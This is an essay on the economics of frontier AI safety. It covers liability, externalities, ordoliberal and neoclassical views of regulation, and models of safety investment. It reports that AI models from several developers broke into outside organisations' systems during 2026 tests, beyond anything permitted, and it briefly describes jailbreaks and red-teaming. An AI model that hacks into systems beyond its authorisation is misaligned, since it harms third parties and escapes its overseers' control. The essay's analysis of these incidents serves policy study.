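# Market-compatible regulation of frontier AI and the incentive to invest in safety

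## What safety costs an AI developer and who bears the harm

In the autumn of 2026, American officials, AI companies and their critics disagreed about how to make the most powerful AI models safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that legal liability was the best safeguard, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Some developers wanted outside evaluators and a coordinated slowing, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Others in the debate wanted licensing, such as the federal permit described in Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026). The dispute involves an old problem in economics, which is how to give a company a reason to prevent harm when most of it would fall on somebody else.

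Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer, and nobody can list in advance everything its users will do with it. Only a few companies, called developers, train such models, partly because computing power is expensive. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports, from the prospectus for the company's share sale, that Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, and later agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI over terms running into 2029.

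### What safety investment consists of

Safety investment is the money, computing power or time that a developer spends to make harm from its models less likely or less severe. Most of it goes into testing, security, safety research and delay. Anthropic is a useful example because in 2026 it published a good deal about its spending, but most of the figures are self-reported and other developers may spend differently.

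Developers test models to find harms before anyone suffers them. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model's safeguards to find gaps. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of developing an internal method that would find as many jailbreaks as the programme's hundreds of participants combined, focusing on the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It declared the goal met in October, in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Outside testing costs money too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece hostile to Amodei's plan, puts Anthropic's contract with the consulting firm Accenture, as an evaluator, at $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year.

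Security keeps outsiders from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it operates. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and began to replace other companies' software with its own. It also moved more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of the dozens it had already moved. Anthropic gave up the work those employees would otherwise have done to make the next model more capable.

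Safety research looks for ways to make models behave as their designers intend (alignment) and to notice when they do not. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers one week at one company and leaves out salaries, security and delay, so it does not show safety's share of the total budget. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it expects its published measurements, including the allocation of computing power, to shift if developers coordinate on their pace. This implies that the present division of effort depends partly on what rivals are doing.

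Delay is the hardest of the four costs to price, and it may well be the largest. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Mathur reports the company's view that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Waiting costs Anthropic the extra revenue that a better model would have brought in sooner, plus any customers who go to a rival in the meantime. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or roughly $630 million a week, but it does not lose that sum during a delay, because its existing models stay on sale.

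Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an op-ed in favour of licensing, cites reported long-term computing commitments by Anthropic of at least $518 billion, about 80% of them non-cancellable, and argues that they create a powerful incentive against any pause. The op-ed has a point, but the incentive comes from the danger of running short of money rather than the size of the contracts, since a fee that falls due whether or not the company waits is no reason to hurry. Anthropic's revenue depends mostly on how much its customers use its models while many of its costs are fixed, and it warned investors that slow growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported.

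### Private return, social return and externalities

The private return on a dollar spent on safety is what the developer itself gains, and the social return is what everybody gains, including the developer. The two are close for some safety work, such as protecting model weights from theft, because the weights are the company's own most valuable property. They are far apart when a filter stops a stranger from getting help with a biological weapon, because nearly all the benefit goes to people who have never bought anything from the developer and will never know they were at risk.

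Economists call the gap an externality: a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it and that its price does not reflect. A columnist for The National explains the problem of frontier AI through the work of the British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou, who analysed externalities more than a century ago. In Pigou's example, a factory produces goods, which its customers pay for, and smoke, which the neighbours breathe. The factory pays for coal and wages but not for the harm to its neighbours' health, so its private cost is lower than its social cost and it makes too much smoke. To internalise an external cost is to make the party that causes it bear it, as a tax on smoke would, so that the party takes it into account when making decisions.

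The incidents of 2026 fit the pattern on a small scale. In July OpenAI announced that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. In the following weeks Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into outside companies or organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases. The developers were running or commissioning the tests, but the damage was to other people's computers. Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face attack did minimal economic damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He is an interested party, but the harm he forecasts would fall on other people and be more than most companies could pay for.

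A developer bears some of the harm its models cause. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors that a failure to manage safety risks could damage its brand and business, and that people could sue it over harm from its models. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a further warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could set off a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic too. Developers can therefore harm one another as well as the public, and a developer that spends on safety also protects its rivals' reputations without being paid for it.

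Knowledge also spills over between companies. Bryan and Teodoridis, in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (2024), note that early inventors make later breakthroughs possible without capturing the profit from them. The same is true of safety techniques. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, counts it as a merit of Anthropic's strategy that other companies can adopt its published safety methods. This benefits the public, but for shareholders it means that the company pays for research its competitors can also use.

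A developer might still spend money on safety without regulation. Bryan and Teodoridis point out that ordinary competition may produce more controllable AI as a by-product, since a model that does what a programmer wants is also a better product for writing code. They warn regulators against assuming a market failure (a case where private incentives lead to a worse result than people could have had) just because a danger exists. It seems fair to conclude that the developer bears some, but not all, of the harm. The size of that share strongly affects its incentive to invest in safety, as a simple calculation shows.

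### How much to spend

Spending on safety has diminishing returns. The first tests catch the obvious faults, and later ones cost more for each fault they find. A sensible society would therefore want the developer to keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size). Each dollar before that point prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, and later dollars prevent less.

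In symbols, let *s* be the spending on safety, *p(s)* the probability of harm at that level of spending, and *H* the size of the harm in money. The total cost to everyone is *s + p(s) × H*. It is lowest where

−*p′(s) × H* = 1,

where −*p′(s)* is the fall in probability that one more dollar buys. This is the efficiency condition. A developer that bears only a share *b* of the harm minimises *s + b × p(s) × H* instead, and stops where −*p′(s) × b × H* = 1. Internalising the harm means raising *b* to 1.

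Suppose, using invented figures, that an accident would cause $50 billion of harm and that its probability is 0.02 × exp(−*s*/100) when a developer spends *s* million dollars on safety. With no spending, the risk is 2% and the expected harm is $1 billion. Each further $100 million cuts the remaining risk by about 63%. The first dollar prevents ten dollars of expected harm. Each later dollar prevents less, and the amount falls to one dollar at *s* = 100 × ln 10, or about $230 million. A developer that bears a share *b* of the harm stops at *s* = 100 × ln(10*b*), or spends nothing if *b* is 10% or less.

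| Share of the harm the developer bears | Spending on safety | Remaining risk | Expected harm to everyone | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $230 million | 0.2% | $100 million | $330 million |
| 50% | $161 million | 0.4% | $200 million | $361 million |
| 20% | $69 million | 1% | $500 million | $569 million |
| 10% | $0 | 2% | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |

In the bottom row, a developer that stands to lose a tenth of $50 billion spends nothing on safety. The first dollar of spending is the most productive, and it prevents only ten dollars of harm. The developer would have borne one of those ten dollars, so it breaks even on the first dollar it spends and loses on every later one. Changes that keep the developer's share below 10% therefore have no effect, and a rule that raised the share from 2% to 8% would leave its spending at zero. Above 10%, most of the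 savings come from the early increases. Raising the share from 10% to 50% saves $639 million in total cost, and raising it from 50% to 100% saves another $31 million.

The threshold depends on the invented figures. If the harm were $500 billion, the first dollar spent on safety would prevent $100 of expected harm, and a developer would begin to spend once it bore more than 1% of the harm. The efficient amount would rise to about $460 million and the remaining risk would fall to 0.02%. Nobody knows the true curve for any frontier model or has measured *b*. But in the real case too, a developer that bears a smaller share of the harm spends less on safety and leaves everyone else with more risk.

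Two objections to the efficiency condition are that it accepts some risk and that it needs a figure for the harm. The op-ed in Common Dreams argues that liability insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards, and that nobody can pay for a catastrophic or existential harm. The point about payment seems right, and it is a serious problem for any instrument that relies on payment. The efficiency condition still holds, but for harms without an agreed price it implies only that developers should spend much more on safety, not how much more.

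The opposite objection, which Bryan and Teodoridis raise, is that making a developer bear all the harm could stop worthwhile projects, because the developer does not capture all the benefit of a breakthrough. To extend the example with two more invented figures, suppose the model is worth $1 billion to the world, of which the developer earns $300 million. A developer that bears all the harm faces a cost of $330 million and drops the project, so the world loses a net gain of $670 million. A developer that bears 10% of the harm faces an expected cost of only $100 million, so it would build even a model that was worth $300 million in total and brought $1 billion of expected harm. The share of harm a developer bears therefore affects both how careful it is and whether it builds the model at all, and the share that is right for the first decision may be too high for the second.

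### The instruments

Lawmakers and companies have several ways to change what a developer does. Disclosure rules make it publish its risk assessments, test results or incidents, so that buyers, investors and courts can act on them. Liability makes it pay damages after harm occurs. Insurance, bonds and taxes charge it for the risk in advance, and subsidies pay for part of the safety work. Licensing requires it to get official permission before a large training run or a release. In a private audit, independent specialists check its practices. Under the proposed Frontier Act, the US government would license these auditors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Agreements to slow down hold rivals to a common pace, so that none falls behind by waiting.

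These can conflict. In November 2026, a White House task force recommended easing liability so that companies would disclose more about their AI (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). In the example, this would lower *b* in exchange for more information.

Each instrument can be judged by whether it leaves prices, entry and the choice of method to firms, which is roughly what "market-compatible" means, and whether it raises what a developer gains from one more dollar of safety. If an official ordered the developer in the example to spend $230 million while it bore only 10% of the harm, it would gain ten cents from the last of those dollars and have a strong incentive to pass off cheaper work as safety. Suppose instead that it had to bear the whole $50 billion, a court could establish the harm afterwards, and the developer had the money to pay. It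 would then choose to spend the same $230 million, and no official would need to know that figure.

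## What makes a regulation market-compatible

The idea of market-compatible regulation comes from ordoliberalism, a school of economics and law that Walter Eucken, Franz Böhm, Wilhelm Röpke and others developed in Germany and in exile in the 1930s and 1940s. They had seen cartels (groups of companies that agree not to compete) spread through German industry, and then the state run the economy by decree. They concluded that the state should set and enforce the rules of competition without steering its results. Neoclassical economics, the mainstream of the discipline, instead favours regulation where the state can correct a market failure at a cost below the benefit. The two schools would agree about many rules for frontier AI, but they disagree about powerful companies and officials who decide case by case.

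### Röpke's test

Röpke (1950) argued in *The Social Crisis of Our Time* that the kind of economic intervention matters more than the amount. He objected to placing policies on a single line from laissez-faire to total state control, because this makes every new rule look like a step towards control. A compatible intervention leaves the price mechanism working, and buyers and sellers adjust to it as they would to any other change in circumstances. An incompatible one paralyses the price mechanism, so officials have to take over its role.

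Röpke paired compatible interventions with incompatible ones. A devaluation changes the price of foreign money and traders adjust to it, whereas under exchange control officials take over balancing supply and demand. A tariff raises the cost of imports much as an obstacle to freight would, but importers still decide how much to bring in, while under a quota the state decides. He also counted laws on shop closing hours as compatible and a ban on investment as incompatible.

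He also argued that one incompatible intervention leads to the next. If a government caps rents below the market level, more people look for homes, builders put up fewer, and tenants stay in homes that no longer suit them. The government then has to ration housing and eventually build it. Similarly, if a government capped the price of computing power, developers would probably want more chips than anyone could supply, and an official would have to decide who got them.

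Röpke classed both devaluation and tariffs as compatible, but he advised against devaluation except in the gravest emergency and thought a tariff could be an intolerable burden. His test shows only whether a market can absorb a rule, not whether the rule does any good. A rule for AI can therefore pass the test and still give a developer no reason to spend on safety.

### Eucken's principles

In *The Competitive Order and Its Implementation*, a translation of a 1949 essay, Eucken (2006) makes a working price system the criterion for every economic measure. He argues that companies should be free to choose what they make, which technology they use and where they sell, but not the rules they compete under. He drew this lesson from the nineteenth century, when states protected property and contracts but let companies shape their markets. Many companies formed cartels and pressure groups, which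 used their influence to obtain laws that protected their positions.

Eucken broke this criterion down into two groups of principles, which Wörsdörfer (2023) tabulates in *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0*. The constituent principles, which all depend on one another, establish the competitive order. They are a competitive economy, stable money, open markets, private property, freedom of contract, liability for one's own decisions, and steady economic policy. The regulating principles repair the order where it fails. They are the control of monopoly, some redistribution of income, the correction of external costs, and action against abnormal supply reactions, such as when workers respond to falling wages by offering more labour, which pushes wages down further.

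Eucken interpreted the principle of open markets broadly, counting investment bans and some licence systems as ways of closing a market, along with private practices such as exclusive contracts and loyalty rebates. He conceded that companies can compete inside a closed market, as German tobacco suppliers did in the 1930s. But he thought closing a market made monopolies much easier to establish, and that this was reason enough to keep markets open.

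Frontier AI is far from the complete competition Eucken wanted, in which each seller is too small to affect the price, like a farmer selling wheat. He contrasted this with the rivalry of two shipping lines or two petroleum groups, which fight for a monopoly and often sell below cost to hurt each other. The handful of companies that train frontier models look more like the petroleum groups. An ordoliberal would therefore see frontier AI as a market that already needs repair, because of both its concentration and its external costs.

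### Why liability belongs to the market

Eucken put liability among the constituent principles, alongside property and contract, because prices are a poor guide when they leave out part of the cost. Companies, however, often describe liability as a burden that the state puts on business.

In the previous section's invented example, an accident would cause $50 billion of harm. Suppose two developers build the same model and each would bear 10% of that harm. The careful one spends the efficient $230 million on safety and expects to lose $10 million from accidents. The careless one spends nothing and expects to lose $100 million. The careless developer is $140 million better off and can undercut its rival, although its model costs the world $670 million more. If both had to pay for all the harm, the careful developer would have the lower costs.

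Eucken wanted competition to resemble a race that the best performer wins. Without liability, a company can win by leaving its costs to other people. Ordoliberals therefore see an exemption from liability as a privilege, and it works much like a subsidy. Küsters and Wörsdörfer (2024) note in *In Search of "Laws of Robotics"* that the liability principle rules out shifting losses onto society. In the posthumous *Grundsätze der Wirtschaftspolitik* (1952), Eucken also wrote that liability makes companies more careful with capital, and he criticised company law for letting owners limit their liability so freely.

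The principle covers only harm, however, so it does not answer Bryan and Teodoridis's worry that full liability could stop worthwhile projects.

### Pigou, Coase and the cost of bargaining

The neoclassical account also begins with external costs. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Pigou proposed taxing activities that harm outsiders and subsidising those that benefit them. In the example, the tax would equal the 90% of expected harm that falls on other people. A developer would owe $900 million if it spent nothing on safety and $90 million if it spent $230 million. It would choose to spend the $230 million, just as it would if it bore all the harm itself.

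Ronald Coase replied in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the parties can sometimes solve the problem themselves. His best-known example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's crops. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, he will build a fence whenever it costs less than the lost crops. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer will pay him to build the fence under the same condition. The law determines who bears the cost, but the fence is built in either case, provided that bargaining costs the two of them little. Coase also pointed out that government action has costs, so the best policy is sometimes to leave a harm alone.

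A bargain over the AI accident could benefit both sides. The people at risk would gain $810 million if the developer spent the efficient amount on safety, and the developer would need only $140 million to agree. But if 300 million people share the risk equally, each of them gains $2.70. Nobody would negotiate a contract for that amount, and anyone who refused to contribute would get the same protection as those who paid. Giving the public a legal right to be safe would not solve the problem, because the developer would then need agreement from all 300 million people, and each could hold out for more money. Many of the people at risk also live abroad or do not know they are at risk.

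Coase accepted this limit, and thought government regulation was particularly likely to help with smoke because smoke affects so many people at once. Bargaining works better between a developer and a business customer, who can agree by contract who pays if a model leaks the customer's data. For harm to strangers, a neoclassical economist still has to compare a tax, a liability rule and direct regulation, each with its own costs.

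### What officials can know

That comparison requires a lot of information. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, and that no central office can collect it. Prices convey some of this knowledge instead. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users economise without needing to know why.

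Hayek's argument limits what Pigou's tax can do, since the official who sets it must estimate how likely an accident is and how much each safeguard helps. The developer knows more about both and gains by understating the danger. Hayek's argument also limits the ordoliberal approach. Eucken thought officials could recognise a lack of competition by certain signs, such as a company keeping the price of its silk goods unchanged after raw silk became cheaper. Such signs are much harder to identify among AI developers, whose products change every few months.

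Hayek's argument is weaker for catastrophic risk than for tin. Prices reflect knowledge only about things that people trade, and nobody trades in the risk that a stranger will use a model to build a weapon. A few companies and research institutes hold most of what is known about that risk, and an inspector could learn a good part of it from them. An inspector would have more trouble keeping up with engineers' practical sense of which safeguard will work on the next model. Hayek's argument is therefore a good reason to let developers choose their methods, but a much weaker reason to let them choose how much risk other people face.

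### Where the two accounts part

The schools disagree most about power. Wörsdörfer explains that Eucken thought large corporations and cartels threatened freedom, just as an overgrown state did. For a neoclassical economist, a company's power is bad to the extent that it raises prices, lowers quality or slows innovation. If a merger would let two leading developers share safety researchers and stop racing each other, the neoclassical economist would weigh the gains against the losses and might approve. An ordoliberal would object to the concentration of power even if the gains exceeded the losses, and would oppose an agreement between developers to slow down for the same reason.

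Cost-benefit analysis weighs the facts of each case, so the best answer may change from one case to the next. Ordoliberals distrust case-by-case decisions because officials with discretion attract lobbyists. They prefer general, predictable rules and accept that these will sometimes give worse results. This preference is harder to apply to frontier AI. When a law covers only five or six companies, legislators know which companies they are, and a general rule comes close to being a decision about each.

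Both disputes stem from a difference in aims. Neoclassical economists want the largest net benefit, while ordoliberals want a lasting order in which no public or private actor can dictate to everyone else. Van Suntum, Böhm and colleagues point out in *Die Bedeutung von Walter Euckens Grundsätzen für die Wirtschaftspolitik von heute* that Eucken expected competition to make the economy efficient as well as limit private power. The two aims therefore usually coincide, but an ordoliberal would give up some efficiency to keep the order.

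Both schools distinguish market-compatible regulation from regulation that is voluntary, light-touch or business-friendly. Liability is compulsory, and full liability for a $50 billion accident would bankrupt many companies, but it is market-compatible because it doesn't dictate prices, entry or methods. An import quota is incompatible even if it is generous enough to affect hardly anyone. Eucken opposed rules that keep newcomers out, although established companies often welcome them. The White House task force's proposal to ease liability in return for disclosure is friendly to business but conflicts with Eucken's liability principle. It could pass the neoclassical test if the extra information prevented more harm than the weaker liability allowed.

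### Four rules for AI developers

Both accounts would accept a rule that developers must publish their test results, because it leaves prices, entry and methods free and gives customers information they need to recognise a safer model and pay more for it. A neoclassical economist would ask what the reports cost and whether anybody acts on them, since the rule rewards safety only if buyers, investors or courts respond. An ordoliberal would worry more about newcomers, because a fixed reporting cost is a greater burden for them than for established developers.

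Followers of Coase and Eucken would also accept a rule that developers pay for the harm they cause, but they might hold different parties liable. If a hospital uses a model carelessly and a patient suffers, a follower of Coase asks whether the hospital or the developer could have prevented the harm more cheaply. Eucken's principle assigns liability to whoever made the decision and profited from it. The answers differ when the party that profits most is not the one that could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

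A permit that developers must buy for each unit of computing power resembles Röpke's tariff, as long as the government sells permits to anyone at a known price. If the government fixed a low total and allocated the permits itself, that would be a quota. An auction of a fixed total falls between the two, because the highest bidders get the permits but large developers might buy most of them. The neoclassical objection is that developers pay for computing power and not for harm. A careful developer and a careless one pay the same for the same training run, so the permit may reduce how much they train without rewarding either for safety. It could also discourage safety research, which uses computing power too.

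A rule that developers must get permission before they train a model comes closest to the ban on investment that Röpke rejected. Eucken's objection was narrower, because the only licence systems on his list were those with a demand test, in which an official decides whether the market has room for another supplier. A licence granted to every applicant who meets published safety standards would leave entry much more open, and Küsters and Wörsdörfer themselves call for third-party certification and licensing. The more an official has to judge each training run, the harder the rule is to reconcile with ordoliberalism, partly because established developers will lobby that official. A neoclassical economist could accept even a discretionary licence if it were the cheapest way to prevent a harm too large for any developer to compensate.

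### Ordoliberal assessments of the EU AI Act

*The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (Wörsdörfer, 2023) assesses a draft of the European Union's main AI law, which the EU adopted in amended form in 2024. The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, had to meet requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight before selling them. Any company that met the requirements could enter the market and set its own prices. This makes the core of the draft compatible in Röpke's sense, although compliance costs money.

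Wörsdörfer praises the draft for being binding law, unlike most earlier AI ethics initiatives, which were voluntary, and for covering foreign companies whose systems affect people in the EU. He also likes its public database of high-risk systems and its new European board, though he thinks the board has too little power and independence.

Wörsdörfer's main complaint is weak enforcement. Most providers would check their own compliance, using standards from private bodies in which industry has significant influence. Providers pay any outside inspectors, which gives the inspectors a reason to be lenient. The draft gave people no right to complain to the authorities or sue a provider when an AI system harmed them. It involved seven kinds of oversight institution with unclear duties, and the European Commission expected enforcement to need only one to 25 extra full-time staff at member-state level.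 He also found too little democratic control over the standards, too little protection for workers and almost nothing about AI's energy use, an external cost of the kind Eucken wanted to correct.

He proposes mandatory third-party audits of all high-risk systems, an independent regulator with powers to investigate, and ways for injured people to seek redress. He notes that the draft left damages to two other directives. The Commission withdrew one of them, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025, so his argument for a stronger liability rule has more force now.

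By contrast, the German economist Achim Wambach fears that the Act could become an entry barrier, especially for smaller companies. In an interview, *The AI Act Shouldn't Stifle the Market Dynamics*, he says that regulation has already slowed down new companies in finance. He offers no measurements, but his concern is relevant because open markets are among Eucken's constituent principles. Wörsdörfer does not include the cost of entry among the draft's seven faults, though compulsory audits would probably raise it.

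It's also doubtful that much of the criticism is ordoliberal. Wörsdörfer describes Röpke's idea of market-conforming policy but hardly applies it to the duties in the draft. His summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (Wörsdörfer, 2024), lists the same seven faults as concerns of "experts" and does not mention Eucken's principles. Many of the faults may be real, but one can object to understaffed regulators or poor protection for workers without any theory of the competitive order.

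Küsters and Wörsdörfer also criticize self-assessment and private standards, and they propose that the EU regulate system prompts, the standing instructions from a developer that a model applies to every user's request. They compare these prompts to Eucken's rules of the game because both set limits within which others act freely. They think clear instructions given in advance can prevent problems that evaluations find only afterwards. They draft nine prompts on subjects from privacy to the environment, including one that tells the model to apply safeguards against malicious use of its outputs. They want citizens' assemblies to help decide the content.

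They acknowledge several difficulties. Models sometimes ignore or misread their instructions, and users find ways around them. Countries might require conflicting prompts, and governments could use the same techniques for censorship. There is also too little research on how well such prompts work.

A further objection to the comparison with Eucken is that his rules bind companies but leave them free to choose their technology, whereas a compulsory prompt puts the state's text inside the product. Another method might prevent the same harm better, and the developer is more likely than the legislator to find it. Developers test models before release, so evaluations do not only find problems afterwards. A compulsory prompt also leaves unchanged the share of the harm that the developer bears. A developer would comply by inserting the required text, and would then gain no more than before from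 another dollar spent on safety.

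## How much safety buyers and investors pay for

A developer whose model causes an accident can lose customers, so *b*, the share of the harm that the developer bears, is above zero even without regulation. In the earlier example, a developer that expected the $50 billion accident to cost it $25 billion in future profits would voluntarily spend $161 million on safety.

The argument that the market rewards safety has four premises: that buyers suffer when a model is unsafe, that they can tell a safe model from an unsafe one, that the people harmed are the buyers, and that the developer expects to stay in business long enough for a bad reputation to hurt it. These premises are plausible for a chatbot that misquotes a refund policy, but much less plausible for a model that helps someone attack a power grid.

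### The reputation argument

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) gives the standard account of why a company would keep a promise of quality that no court enforces. In their model, buyers can't judge the product before they buy it, but they stop buying from the company once the product falls short of the promise. A company that cheats therefore saves money once but loses all its later sales. It keeps its promise as long as the present value of the profit on those sales is greater than the saving.

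Suppose a developer could save $230 million by skipping its safety work, but its customers would notice within the year and leave for good. At an interest rate of 10%, a profit of $23 million a year forever is worth $230 million today, so a developer that expects to earn more than $23 million a year has a reason to do the work. It loses that reason if competition pushes the price down to the cost of making a good product, because it then has no future profit to protect.

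The account fits faults that customers experience themselves. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay him about C$812. Although the sum was trivial, the case drew significant publicity, and an airline has good reason to pay more for a chatbot that states its policies accurately.

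Other safety measures make the product worse for the person paying for it. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons will sometimes refuse a legitimate biologist. The biologist has to put up with these refusals for the protection of other people, so a model with weaker safeguards may suit the biologist better.

Buyers can also detect only some faults. A company that runs thousands of conversations a day will soon find out if its chatbot gives bad legal advice once in every thousand, but a clean record is weak evidence that a developer takes care to prevent rare disasters. With the earlier example's risks of 2% and 0.2% per model, a careless developer would have no accident across ten models 82% of the time, and a careful one 98% of the time. Buyers could rely on test results instead, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by international experts led by the computer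 scientist Yoshua Bengio, points out that developers have incentives to withhold important information.

The premise that the people harmed are the buyers is the weakest of the four. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but only about as much as they paid in legal penalties. Investors evidently did not expect customers to leave, presumably because the pollution had harmed people other than the companies' customers. The attack on Hugging Face was similar, since OpenAI's customers could go on using its products. Customers might react more strongly to a developer whose model had killed people, and some would leave out of conscience or to avoid the association.

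A frontier developer's value lies mostly in profits it hasn't made yet, so it should have a lot to lose. Studies of product recalls support this up to a point. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) found that drug recalls cost shareholders far more than the direct expense of withdrawing the product, though later researchers disputed a similar finding about cars.

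There is little evidence on how much buyers and investors value safety in AI. In February 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after its chatbot Bard made a factual error about a space telescope in an advertisement. The error injured nobody, and investors seem to have worried about Google falling behind in AI, not about safety. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when their models broke into other organisations in the summer of 2026, so their investors' reaction can't be measured from a share price. A developer that is short of cash, or afraid that a rival will overtake it this year, may care little about its reputation five years from now.

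### One developer and several competing clients

Many people use frontier models through applications built by other companies. When an application fails, they blame the company that built it, and the developer bears the loss only if that company passes it on. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much of the loss reaches the developer. Tsoy assumes that one developer sells access to several competing clients, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer their customers. If the chatbot gives bad advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses money or goodwill. The developer is not liable and its reputation does not suffer, so its only reason to invest in safety is that clients may pay more for a safer model.

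The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each client then bargains with it separately over the access fee. Next, each client decides how much safety training to add for its own use, and finally the clients choose how much to sell. Tsoy solves the game backwards from the last step because each company anticipates what the others will do later.

Accidents enter as a cost of production. A client's cost for each unit it sells is

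*a* + *d* / *N*^β,

where *N* is the effective amount of safety training data, *d* sets the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, and β describes how fast they fall. The client's own data count in full towards *N*. The developer's data count for less, because they are less relevant to what the client does, but they benefit every client at once.

A client that competes with others has two reasons to make its chatbot safer. Fewer accidents lower its costs on existing sales, and lower costs let it take sales from its rivals, whose losses it ignores. For four clients whose services are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that for each dollar a client gains by cutting its accident costs, the other three together lose 50 cents. If accident costs halve whenever the training data double, each client aims for a level of safety 41% above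 the one that would maximise the whole industry's profits, so all four would earn more if they could agree on a lower level.

Adding competitors does not necessarily make products safer. In the same example, going from two clients to four lowers the safety level each aims for by about 12%, because each sells less and so gains less from a lower unit cost. Competition pushes clients above the safety level that would suit the industry, but that level itself falls as profits shrink.

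The industry's profit is a poor measure of what is good for the public. Tsoy also calculates "market welfare", which adds what consumers gain from cheaper and better services. By that measure the four clients do slightly too little on safety, although they would do too much if their services were very close substitutes. Market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. When Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix, the best level of safety usually rises but can fall. It can fall because safer chatbots make the service cheaper, so people buy more of it, and some accidents happen however much training the chatbot has had.

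Suppose one more dollar of the developer's safety training would save each of its four clients 40 cents, or $1.60 in all. If the developer and its clients have equal bargaining power, and clients pay a flat subscription, the developer's total fees rise by half of that, or 80 cents, so it doesn't spend the dollar. The clients would gain by jointly promising a higher fee in return for a safer model. But they bargain one at a time, after the developer has decided what to spend, and no client wants to pay for training that its rivals would get as well.

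This underinvestment can waste money without making products less safe. As long as the clients do some training of their own, they make up for whatever the developer leaves out, but the products cost more because four companies each do work that the developer could have done once. Products are less safe than they should be only when the developer ought to go beyond the level that clients would reach by themselves. The developer invests more when it has many clients, because it collects a little from each, and with enough of them it does all the training. It also invests more under flat subscriptions than under usage charges, which lead clients to sell less.

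Tsoy also finds that moving some existing liability from clients to the developer changes only the fees, provided the two sides bargain over the client's safety spending as well as the price. The developer charges more to cover its new risk, and everyone invests in safety as before, much as Coase would have predicted.

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, and the mathematics depends on that exclusion. Accident costs have to be small compared with the client's business, grow in proportion to use, and fall smoothly as training data accumulate. These assumptions are reasonable for rude or mistaken chatbots, but they don't cover a single event that could ruin the client, or harm for which the client never pays. The analysis also includes only one developer. Tsoy argues that rival developers would lower the fees without changing the investment, as long as clients find it costly to switch.

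### When a weak standard makes products less safe

*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) shows that a minimum safety standard for companies that sell AI products to the public, a natural remedy if the market provides too little safety, can leave the product less safe than no standard at all. The paper considers a developer that builds a general model and a client that adapts it for a particular market. Each can invest in safety and in performance, and they share the revenue. A regulator may set a minimum safety level for the developer's model, the client's finished product, or both.

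Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) analysed a simpler version with safety alone in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. Let revenue equal the safety of the finished product, *y*, and let the two companies split it equally. The developer brings the model to a safety level *x* at a cost of *x*², and the client raises it to *y* at a cost of (*y* − *x*)². With no rule, each company adds safety until the next unit costs as much as the half unit of revenue it brings in. Each therefore adds 0.25, and the product reaches 0.5. The table shows the calculated results under different floors.

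| Rule | Developer adds | Client adds | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Client's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Client must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
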